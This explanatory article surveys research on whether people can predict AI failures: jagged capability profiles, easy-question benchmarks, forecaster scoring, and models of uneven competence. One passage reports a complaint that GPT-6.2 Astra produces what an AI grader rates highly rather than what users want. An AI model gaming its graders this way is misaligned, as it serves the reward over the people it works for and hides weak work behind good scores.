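# Whether humans can predict where current AI systems fail

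## What counts as predicting a failure

AI systems can do some tasks that human experts can't, but they fail at others that most people find easy. Predicting a failure means saying, before a system produces an output, that the output will be wrong. Anyone who relies on these systems already does some of this when choosing which answers to double-check and which tasks to hand over. Researchers have tried to measure how well people predict failures and whether statistical tools do better.

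A proof announced in November 2026 is a clear case of the unevenness. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

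Four days after the announcement, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of questions that ordinary adults can answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. The answer is four, and models from more than one company get it wrong. In July, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) reported a similar lapse in *An Exam for Active Observers*. They asked Claude Fable 5, which then topped most rankings for reasoning and coding, to count the separate regions in five pictures. The model got none of the five right, while three people got all five.

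Claude and its competitors are large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trains a small one from scratch on written-out solutions to a sliding-tile puzzle, so that predicting the next "word" means choosing the next move. An agent is a language model that has tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and is allowed to take many steps towards a goal. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers say a system has a "jagged" profile when it succeeds at some hard tasks but fails at some easy ones.

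An output counts as a failure here if it is wrong or if it falls below a stated standard for the task, whatever the cause. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, though much of their work may have been accurate.

### Four things a person might predict

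The easiest thing to predict is a system's average score, the share of tasks of a given kind that it gets right. A benchmark measures this almost directly, provided that future tasks resemble the ones in the benchmark. But the average doesn't show which tasks the system will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) imagines six self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. System A's results depend on how winding the road is, system B's on how thick the fog is, and two other systems' on both. No simple rule fits the remaining two, and there may be no pattern to find. A passenger who knows only the average can't distinguish between the six cars, but one who knows that system A's results depend on the road could look at a map before deciding whether to get in.

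Looking at the map is a prediction about kinds of task. It depends on finding the right feature, and the feature most people would try first is difficulty. That can mislead. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a study of trivia questions in French, models did get worse as the labelled difficulty rose, from 60% correct on beginner questions to 48% on expert ones. On the six topics that models handled worst, however, they stayed close to random guessing at every level, while five French speakers declined gradually from beginner to expert. Within those topics the difficulty label said almost nothing about the models. (Five people is a small group, so the human half of the comparison is rough.)

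An item-level prediction is a statement, made before seeing the output, about whether a model will succeed on one particular item, such as a single question. It has to be a probability because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that can answer a question may get it right on one run and wrong on the next. The best models that Kelly and colleagues tested were right far more often on a single try than they were consistently right over repeated tries and close variants of a question.

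Finally, a prediction can include the direction of an error. A person may know that an estimate is probably wrong without knowing whether it is too high or too low, but sometimes the direction is easier to predict than the error itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a typical counting failure in which a model finds five or six of ten scattered objects and stops. Someone who has seen this a few times can expect the next count to be low and correct for it, without knowing which pictures will cause trouble. Zhang and colleagues also describe models that merge or split neighbouring objects. A person who expects these errors is much less able to predict the direction, because the count could be too high or too low.

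A person can be good at one of these without being good at another. Suppose a model is about to answer 100 questions and will get 90 right. For each question, three people write down how likely the model is to answer correctly.

Suppose three people estimate the chance that an AI system will answer each of 100 questions correctly, and the system fails ten. Ana writes 90% beside every question. Ben writes 50% beside 20 questions he distrusts and 100% beside the other 80, and all ten failures are among his 20. Cleo also writes 50% beside 20 questions and 100% beside the rest, but she picks the 20 that look hard to her, and only two of the failures are among them.

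All three expect 90 correct answers, so they all have the average score exactly right, but only Ben knows anything about where the failures are. If Cleo checks the 20 answers she distrusts, she will catch two mistakes, the same number she could expect to catch by checking 20 answers chosen at random.

### Three ways to score a forecaster

Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Where Ben gave the model a 50% chance of being right, it got 10 of 20 right, and where he said 100%, it got 80 of 80, so he was perfectly calibrated. Where Cleo said 50%, it got 18 of 20, and where she said 100%, it got 72 of 80, so she was too pessimistic about the first group and too optimistic about the second.

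Ana is perfectly calibrated too, but she lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random confidence levels would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Ben gave all his wrong answers 50% confidence. Of his 90 correct answers, 80 received more than that and 10 received the same, so his AUC is (80 + 5) / 90, or about 0.94. Ana gave all her answers the same confidence, so her AUC is 0.5.

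The Brier score combines the two qualities in one number. It is the mean squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Ben scores 0.5² = 0.25 on each of 20 questions and 0 on the others, for a mean of 0.05. Ana scores 0.1² = 0.01 on each of 90 questions and 0.9² = 0.81 on each of the other 10, for a mean of 0.09.

| | Expected number correct | Calibrated? | AUC | Brier score |
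|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | yes | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Ben | 90 | yes | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Cleo | 90 | no | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Both scores can make a forecaster look better than he is. If Ben halved every probability he wrote, his AUC would stay at 0.94 because the ranking would not change, but he would now be predicting that the model fails at least half the time. A Brier score can look good even when the forecaster cannot tell which questions the model will get wrong, and this problem grows as models improve. If a model gets 97% of questions right, a person who writes 97% for every question earns a Brier score of about 0.03, which looks excellent, without identifying a single likely failure. A Brier score therefore means little until one compares it with the score that a constant forecast would earn on the same questions.

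None of the three, when applied to right-or-wrong outcomes, registers the direction of an error. For that the literature has a different idea.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, set out the idea of efficiency in the 2010s on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within a domain, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". This definition excludes lucky guesses and moves that only look like mistakes to someone who understands less than the agent does.

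A system is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict a directional bias in its estimates. In the article's example, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, may not know the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But nobody should expect to know beforehand that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could use the same reasoning to find the error and lower its estimate. An efficient system can therefore be badly wrong, but you cannot reliably predict whether its estimate will be too high or too low.

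Share prices are the closest existing parallel. When they fall sharply, the market was in a sense mistaken the day before, yet people who think they can reliably predict 10% monthly moves in the largest American companies are also mistaken. The parallel is imperfect because a trader can see the price when judging whether it is too high, whereas a person making an item-level prediction has not yet seen the output. Someone who correctly counts four mugs in the picture will recognise "five" as too high when it appears, but may have no idea beforehand whether the model will say five. A person can therefore be better than a system at a task and still be poor at predicting when the system will fail.

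A system is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. Chess is the clearest example. An ordinary player who sees a strong program make a strange move should conclude that the move is better than it looks, because the player cannot find an improvement by studying the board. The article does not extend this claim to a grandmaster with hours to think, because the chess programs of its day were not yet so strong that one could dismiss, without checking, the idea that a human had found a better move. Markets are not a parallel example, because a price does not choose between plans. Companies are not instrumentally efficient either, since a company's shares often rise when it finally drops a policy that outsiders had long recognised as an error.

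The phrase "by the system's own preferences" matters for current AI because training may give a model a different goal from the user's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If that is right, a disappointed user has found a failure, but not necessarily a better strategy for the goal that training gave the model. Most tests avoid this problem by setting a goal, such as winning the game or passing the maintainers' review, and checking whether an expert can achieve it better.

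One commenter under the Arbital article argues that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost none, since a system can be economically important or dangerous while people still beat it at something. The commenter makes one exception, for how hard it becomes for humans to do anything useful. This seems right about danger, but the exception is close to what a person reviewing an AI system's work needs to know, which is whether the review can add anything.

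Another commenter offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. If it never knowingly keeps a bias and is better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors, then it would already have predicted and removed any error humans could predict. The argument is useful mainly for identifying these two premises, which are assumptions about an imagined system. High ability doesn't guarantee either of them. A model that stops counting at six of ten objects either does not foresee the error or does not act on it, while a person who has seen the model do this before can predict the error and correct for it.

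### Whose prediction, and when

Efficiency is relative to an observer, so a claim about it must specify both the system and the observer. The same chess program may be efficient relative to a casual player but not relative to a grandmaster with hours to think. An observer with records of the system's past answers is better placed than one without. The observer can also be a statistical model, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* discusses models built solely to predict another system's success. The system's tools matter too. On the picture tests of Zhang and colleagues, agents that could write and run their own image-analysis code did far better than any model working without tools, though still well short of people. Whether experts can predict where Claude fails therefore depends on the version of Claude, its tools, the domain, and how much time and information the experts have.

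A claim that people can predict a system's failures also needs a date, because people learn. An observer who could not foresee a system's mistakes in the first week of use may foresee many after a month. The systems change at least as fast. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* that Fable 5.2 had arrived by 9 November, so users had about ten weeks to learn how Fable 5.1 behaved.

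A correct statement about what an AI system cannot do can soon become false, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis. On 12 August 2026, *Scientific American* published Howlett's article *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, which explained that Claude had made progress on a related question but could not prove the hypothesis. Alpöge announced the proof one hundred days later. Yudkowsky says, in a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that a week before the proof forecasters still expected it in 2035.

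Lists of easy failures also go out of date, though how fast is harder to say. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had missed in May or June 2026. By November the five best models were getting 96% to 98% of the finished set right on a single try, so someone who predicted that they would make the same mistakes seen in the spring would nearly always have been wrong. This is partly because of the selection rule. A single miss in twenty attempts was enough to include a question, so many of the "failures" may have been rare from the start. Old weaknesses can also come back. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user meant, a fault he had thought belonged to earlier models.

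## Tests where models beat experts and miss easy questions

The jagged pattern is older than language models. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that high-level reasoning takes relatively little computation and low-level perception takes a great deal. In 2020, GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, learned complex language tasks from a few examples but could not do simple arithmetic reliably.

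The word "jagged" comes from a field experiment with management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 758 people at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in using it. The researchers had prepared 18 tasks they judged to be inside the model's "frontier", such as thinking up a new shoe for a neglected market. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored over 40% higher. The researchers had also prepared a business problem they judged to be outside the frontier, which required combining figures from a spreadsheet with remarks in interview notes. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it correctly than those without.

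The researchers chose the business problem because they could tell that GPT-4 would handle it badly. The consultants had no such warning, and many seem to have trusted a wrong answer. Judging the task by how hard it looked would not have helped them much either, because apparent difficulty did not track what the AI could do, as Morris and colleagues summarise the result. GPT-4 and the percentages are long out of date, but the term is still used. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined "jagged intelligence" for the same pattern.

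### Scores on easy tasks in 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* directly tests whether capable models miss easy questions. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, started with elementary mistakes by models that people had posted on social media after new releases. They sorted the mistakes by the skill involved and wrote new questions for each skill. Reviewers kept a question only if it was simple to explain, people could solve it without special knowledge, and a failure would look absurd for such a capable system. Each question they kept has three variants that change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

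The finished exam has 136 families, or 544 questions, and 18 models took it. The five best scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model solved it consistently. On this stricter measure, they ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal names GPT-6.2 Astra as the top scorer, and 92.4% was still the leading score on 4 December, when Rojas (2026) reported on the exam in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

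Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. These include misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Rojas also reports that 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include a picture. A reviewer who checked only the answers to those questions would therefore catch at least 73% of the mistakes, which is only a little better than checking the same number of answers at random.

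Models did far worse on ActiveVision, a set of picture tests by Zhang and colleagues. Its 17 tasks require looking back at the image repeatedly, for example to follow a rope through its crossings or find every copy of an odd shape. A program draws each scene, so the right answer is known exactly, and an image generator then turns the drawing into something like a photograph. The best model, GPT-5.5, answered 9 of 85 items correctly (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5 answered three items correctly. Three people averaged 96.1%, which is also good evidence that the image generator had not made the recorded answers wrong. Coding agents using their own image-analysis code scored between 24.7% and 50.6%, and often failed to notice when that code gave a wrong result.

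These failures were easy to predict for anyone who knew about the weakness. A person who predicted that GPT-5.5 would fail every item would have been right on 89% of them. It is harder for a user to recognise that a question about an ordinary photograph is of the same type.

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a related test of 125 interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A player might have to click and drag to turn a sofa round the corner of a corridor, seeing the result of each move. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 65.3%, and no other model passed 60%. Three of the researchers, who had taken no part in building or reviewing the puzzles, solved 94.1% and needed about half a minute for each. These three are not a random sample of the public, and the models ran at a medium setting for how long they reason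 before acting. On one version of each puzzle, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 67.2% at its lowest setting to 83.2% at its highest. The study did not test GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Right once and right every time

Two hypothetical models each take a ten-question quiz four times. Model A answers the same nine questions correctly every time and always misses the tenth. Model B has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt. Both score 90% on average.

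Pass^4 is the share of questions that a model gets right on all four attempts, and pass@4 is the share that it gets right at least once. Model A scores 90% on both because it misses the same questions every time. Model B has an independent 90% chance of getting each question right on each attempt, so it scores 0.9⁴, or about 66%, on pass^4 and 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, on pass@4. Someone who has watched A take the quiz once can predict all its later mistakes, but B's past attempts don't show which question it will miss next.

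The gap between the two kinds of score is therefore evidence of how predictable failures are, and the TuringSpace results allow a rough calculation. Each puzzle comes in three versions with different layouts and objects, and Ding and colleagues report how often a player solved all three. The last column below shows the single-version score cubed, which is what that figure would be if failures fell on puzzles at random.

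| | Solved, one version | Solved, all three versions | All three, if failures were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 58.4% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 45.6% | 28% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 57.9% | 32.0% | 19% |
| People | 94.1% | 84.8% | 83% |

People's mistakes look scattered, although a different person played each version, so this compares three players rather than one player across versions. The models' mistakes tend to recur on the same puzzles. GPT-6 Astra falls about halfway between model A, whose failures always recur, and model B, whose failures are random. After it solves one version of a puzzle, it has a 79% chance (58.4 / 74.1) of solving both the others, compared with 55% if its failures were random. A track record on nearly identical tasks therefore helps predict success, but the model still has about a one in five chance of failing at least one of the other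 versions.

*Humanity's First Exam* supports the same conclusion. If passing a family of questions means answering all four correctly on each of four attempts, a model needs sixteen right answers. Models that get 96% to 98% right on a single try would then pass between 52% and 72% of families if their failures were random. The best five passed 85.8% on average, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a minority of families. The same five models score 100% on the exam's more lenient measure, which gives credit for a success on any of the repeated tries. Kelly and colleagues read this as evidence that the models have the ability but use it inconsistently. A forecaster who said that these models can't solve a given family would therefore be wrong about every family in the exam.

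The two measures give very different scores for weaker models. One model scored 18.6% when Kelly and colleagues required consistency, about 80 points below its score on the lenient measure. Even small error rates matter when an agent works through many steps. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of having made no errors drops below one half at the 23rd step.

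### Questions chosen because a model missed them

None of this shows how often models fail on easy questions in general. The seeds of *Humanity's First Exam* are questions that some model had already missed, and selecting questions this way skews the failure rate, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose there are 10,000 easy questions. A model has a 1% chance of error per attempt on 9,900 of them and a 50% chance on the other 100, so it errs on about 1.5% of attempts overall. If every question is asked twenty times, the list of questions that the model misses at least once will include practically all of the 100 error-prone questions, but also about 1,800 of the others, because 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%. If the listed questions are then asked again, the error rate is 3.6%, more than double the overall rate, even though the model nearly always gets 95% of them right. The 100 error-prone questions cause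 almost three quarters of these new errors, but a single miss is not enough to identify them.

The real procedure was more complicated, with several models and a later test on newer ones. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions for their "shock value". Both filters make sense for an exam meant to find weaknesses, but they make the exam a poor guide to the error rate in everyday use.

Designers of hard tests use the same filter. *Humanity's Last Exam*, the collection of 2,500 specialist questions whose name Kelly and colleagues play on, left out any question that an AI answered correctly during development (Neuroscience News, *Humanity's Last Exam*). This is partly why early scores were low. Someone who looked only at the two exams would see models failing hard and easy questions, but not the many questions of both kinds that models had answered correctly.

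For ActiveVision, Zhang and colleagues took three operations from research on human vision (scanning a whole scene, tracing a line, and comparing details across regions) and wrote tasks that need them. For TuringSpace, Ding and colleagues required that each puzzle be easy for people and depend on the layout of a scene. Neither team started from a list of a model's mistakes, so their scores are better evidence about the skills they measure. But both teams chose an area where they had reason to expect a gap between people and models, so GPT-5.5's overall score of 10.6% on ActiveVision can't be used to estimate how often it misreads a receipt.

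Google is now inviting the public to extend its exam. Rojas describes a contest, open until 15 December and offering $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Winning entries would not prove that people can foresee failures, because an entrant can try two hundred questions and submit the one the models got wrong without predicting which it would be.

### Models that fail in different places

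Evidence from programming suggests that learning where one model fails does little to help a user predict where another will. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), experienced engineers wrote 100 requests for changes to software projects they knew well. A typical request runs to about 150 words, and the engineer's own solution changes several hundred lines of code. Seven models tried each task five times in October 2026, and a grader written for that task could award partial credit.

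Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their scores on individual tasks correlate at only 0.42, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. On 14 tasks their scores differ by 40 points or more, with Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six.

Users also can't assume that a stronger model will do at least as well on every task. On a task about how a program called Asynq should handle a job canceled while running, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.6%, though its overall average is less than half of Opus's.

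The two leading models also differ in how reliably they repeat a success. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and on all five attempts on 9. GPT-6 Astra earned it at least once on 36 tasks and on all five attempts on 15. A team with a good way to check results might prefer to run Opus 5.5 several times, while a team that will use the first result has reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra. Vrdoljak and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

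The correlation of 0.42 probably overstates how different the models are. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected the final tasks to be difficult for current models, which tends to remove tasks that both leaders do well on. On a broader set, with many tasks that both solve, their scores would very likely correlate more strongly. The models also share some failures, with all seven scoring between 2.3% and 2.7% on one task about a compiler and both leaders scoring below 60% on 20 tasks.

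Different models seem more likely to struggle with the same kinds of task than to fail the same particular tasks. In Ding and colleagues' TuringSpace results, puzzles that unfold over time were the hardest category for almost every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Knowing which kinds of task are hard for one company's model probably helps predict where another's will fail, but knowing that a model fails a particular programming task may not.

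### Measuring a jagged profile

"Jagged" is so far only a metaphor. Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to put numbers on it in January 2026. The first step is to express a model's score on each task in terms of how much people vary on the same task:

z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

A z of 0 means that the model equals the average person, and a z of 2 puts it two standard deviations above, higher than about 98% of people if their scores follow a bell curve. To stop a single superhuman result from swamping the rest, the method cuts off every z at a limit such as 3 in either direction. The list of z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile. Its standard deviation is the jaggedness index, J:

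J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the mean of the z-scores. A model that beats people by the same margin at everything has a J of 0, and so does one that trails them by the same margin at everything.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tasks, the AIME and ARC-AGI-1. The AIME is an American mathematics contest for school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual pattern puzzles.

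| | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in roughly the top 3% of contestants at mathematics and the bottom 16% of people at the puzzles. Its successor improved at both, but much more at the puzzles, so the gap between the z-scores narrowed.

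Part of that smoothing comes from the test. The contest has 15 questions, with a mean score of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so a perfect score gives a z of only 2.5. Gemini 3 Pro was already near that ceiling. A later model could prove famous theorems without raising its mathematics score, while any progress on the puzzles up to the same level would still lower J. The cut-off at 3 has the same effect. J is therefore better for detecting low points than for measuring how far the high points have risen. Morris and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration of the method and leave the measurement of real models to later work.

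The choice of tasks also matters. They could come from a theory of human cognition, a catalogue of practical skills or records of what people use AI for. A cognitive list is short and stable but may be a poor guide to real work. A list drawn from actual use is closer to what people care about, but it changes as the use changes. With any of these lists, J describes broad areas, so two models with the same J could differ completely in how easy it is to predict which question they will miss next. Morris and colleagues suggest a relevant measurement, which compares a model's tested profile with the profile its users perceive. A large difference would show that users expect strengths and weaknesses in the wrong places.

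A deeper objection to the idea of jaggedness is that "easy" and "hard" here mean easy and hard for people, whose own abilities would look uneven if a calculator's were the standard. Morris and colleagues accept this and call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". By their definition, a model is smooth if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses matches people's, and nothing about how a model works requires it to share that pattern.

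*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a related mistake, "anthropocentric bias". Researchers make it when they dismiss an ability because a model does not show it in a human way, or when they hold models to a standard that people would not meet either. Requiring models to succeed on every repeat may be an example of the second. People in TuringSpace scored 94.1% on one version but 84.8% when they had to get all three right, and few adults would answer sixteen simple questions about coffee mugs without a mistake. Comparisons can also be unfair when human participants get instructions and practice trials and models get neither.

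The objection works against the claim that a model which miscounts mugs must be stupid, or that its proofs must be a trick. It has less force when the question is whether people can predict failures, because people who lack other information will rely on their own sense of what is easy. If the mismatch between human and model difficulty misleads them, their predictions will be worse. The objection also suggests that failures which look scattered on a scale of human difficulty may follow a pattern on some other scale, and a person who knew that scale could predict them. Whether a question includes a picture is a crude example of such a scale.

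### Whether the low points are filling in

Models' scores have risen quickly on several tasks they used to do badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, well below the human average of 64.2%, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 75%. CAPTCHAs provide a longer record because they are designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. Ding and colleagues note that agents now solve conventional CAPTCHAs, such as distorted text and picture grids, with high success rates. They built TuringSpace because a useful CAPTCHA must test a different ability once machines have mastered the old one.

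Targeted training can reduce a specific weakness. Ding and colleagues took a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, that solved 1.6% of their puzzles and trained it on 55,000 worked solutions. It then solved 33.1% of the test puzzles, slightly more than Kimi K3, a model over 250 times its size. The test used new versions of the same 125 puzzles, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the formats. But the small model also improved on seven other benchmarks, including by 9.9 points on questions about videos of real rooms, which suggests it had learned something more general.

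Longer reasoning is a less dependable fix. On TuringSpace, it raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 29.6% to 74.4%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed close to 30% at every setting. Zhang and colleagues found that longer reasoning hardly narrowed the gap between models and people on ActiveVision, and Kelly and colleagues found much smaller gains on pictures than on text. Weaknesses in vision may therefore last longer than those in language, at least until developers train for them directly.

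Overcoming one weakness does not always help a model with similar ones. Two of the agents that Ding and colleagues tested had already learned to solve common CAPTCHAs, but they solved only 3.5% and 1.6% of the spatial ones. The small model that had practised on spatial puzzles, however, also improved at conventional CAPTCHAs it had never seen. A user who hears that a new model has overcome an old weakness therefore cannot assume that it will also do better at similar tasks.

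## Explanations of why competence is uneven

A user who knew why a model fails could predict its failures on tasks nobody has tried. Researchers have proposed several causes, but a cause helps with prediction only if it depends on something the user can observe before the model answers.

### Gaps between known answers

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) places all possible tasks along a line. Nearby tasks have similar right answers, and the differences between answers are random and tend to grow with distance. (The answers follow a Brownian motion, so the variance of the difference between two answers equals the distance between the tasks.) The AI system knows the right answer at randomly scattered points on the line. For any task in between, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line between the nearest known answers on either side, which is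 the best guess its data allow.

How far off the guess is likely to be depends on where the task falls. If the nearest known points are at distances a and b on either side, the expected squared error is

σ² = ab / (a + b)

This is zero at a known point, is largest in the middle of a gap, and averages one sixth of the gap's length over the gap. The user doesn't know where the known points are, so they can't tell a safe task from a risky one.

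Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person at a random place on the bridge has an 80% chance of being on a long span. Walkers therefore experience an average span of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres, an effect that statisticians call the inspection paradox.

Suppose each use of the system is worth 1 minus the expected squared error, and not using it is worth 0. Someone who knew only the 5-metre average would expect to gain 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17, per task. The actual gain depends on what the user can see.

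| What the user knows | Tasks given to the system | Average gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individual tasks | all | −0.13 |
| Which spans are short | those on short spans | +0.13 |
| The expected error at every point | those with expected error below 1 | +0.24 |

The same system is worth using in every row except the first. The problem remains with better models. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the system worth using everywhere, but walkers still spend 80% of their time on the longer spans. When the known points are randomly placed, 5% of gaps are more than three times the average length, and about 20% of tasks fall inside them, however many points there are.

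The inspection paradox distorts benchmarks less than it may seem to, because a benchmark samples questions rather than gaps. A benchmark that drew its questions the way users draw their tasks would reflect users' 6.8-metre experience. Gans points out that problems arise when a benchmark favours topics that the training data cover well.

The model implies that users should distrust AI systems on tasks far from anything in the training data. Few users can measure that distance, and Gans shows that learning it from experience is slow when tasks vary in many ways. The model also assumes that the system always makes the best guess its data allow, so a user who knows no more answers than the system can't predict the direction of its errors. This makes the system epistemically efficient relative to that user. Real systems often aren't epistemically efficient, and random gaps in knowledge would not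 produce a bias such as regularly stopping a count too early.

### A small network with a two-layer task

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses a task so small that the right answer to every input is known. On each turn, a neural network receives a "board" of four records, each of which puts a weight into one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper layer uses only the first slot's total, which determines whether the board is low, neutral or high. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The network must give probabilities for the next board's category. When the switch is off, the next board is low with probability 1/2 and high with probability 1/4. When the switch is on, these two probabilities are swapped.

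Tsiokos trained networks on the predictions alone, without showing them the totals. On ordinary sequences the networks were almost perfect, with an average error of at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 bits for a predictor that ignores earlier boards. Tsiokos then built sequences in which up to eight neutral boards follow a high or low one, so the networks had to remember the switch. In the worst cases their probabilities were off by about 0.25, the entire difference between "on" and "off". These failures hardly affect the average because long neutral runs are rare, and eight neutral boards in a row occur with a probability of about 1 in 65,000.

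To find out what the networks had learned about the totals, Tsiokos fitted probes, simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's internal state. The probes got the first slot's total right on 26% to 37% of boards before the networks' training and on 97% to 98% after it. For the four slots that don't affect the prediction, accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. A more flexible probe still got about 38% of those totals right, so some of the information was probably present but harder to extract.

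Even the total that the networks needed was sometimes unreliable. In a later set of three networks, 433 of the 473 misread boards had a first total at or next to a cut-off between categories. A reviewer who checked only boards like these, which make up 3.8% of all boards, would catch 92% of the misreadings, about 24 times as many as by checking the same number at random. But the reviewer would have to know the rule and its cut-offs, and no one has a description like that for most of what people ask of Claude or GPT-6. Knowing the rule would not explain every error either. Tsiokos examined 42 sequences with large errors and could not find the cause of 19.

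Missing data can't be the only cause of these failures. The networks misread at most two boards when Tsiokos supplied the exact totals with a separate input for each possible value, but between 10 and 317 when the same totals were supplied as ordinary numbers. The training sequences were identical, so the difference came from the form of the information.

The networks have about 40,000 parameters, and each condition rests on three training runs. The study shows that a network can have near-perfect average performance and readable internal information and still fail seriously, so neither should be treated as proof that a large model is reliable. Tsiokos leaves untested how common such failures are in large models and whether they have the same causes there.

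### Proposed causes in large models

The most popular explanation is reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and whatever earned a reward is strengthened. Rewards are easiest to assign when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) argued that models "spike" in ability near such domains. This explanation predicts mistakes on everyday judgements that no program scores. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes Karpathy's complaint that Claude Opus 4.7 could restructure a program of 100,000 lines and yet advise walking to a car wash, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

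The explanation does not predict that models will miscount shapes in a picture. A company could write a program that draws a chosen number of shapes, and so generate as many checkable examples as it liked. Perhaps companies had not yet done so, but to predict the failure for that reason, a user would need to know what companies train on, which they rarely publish in detail.

Experiments also show that the benefits of training spread unevenly. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where and What to Reward?* that training on checkable answers improved reasoning but helped open-ended conversation much less than training on human preferences did. This fits Karpathy's account. However, training on open-ended conversation also greatly improved reasoning and coding, so a skill can improve a great deal without checkable rewards of its own.

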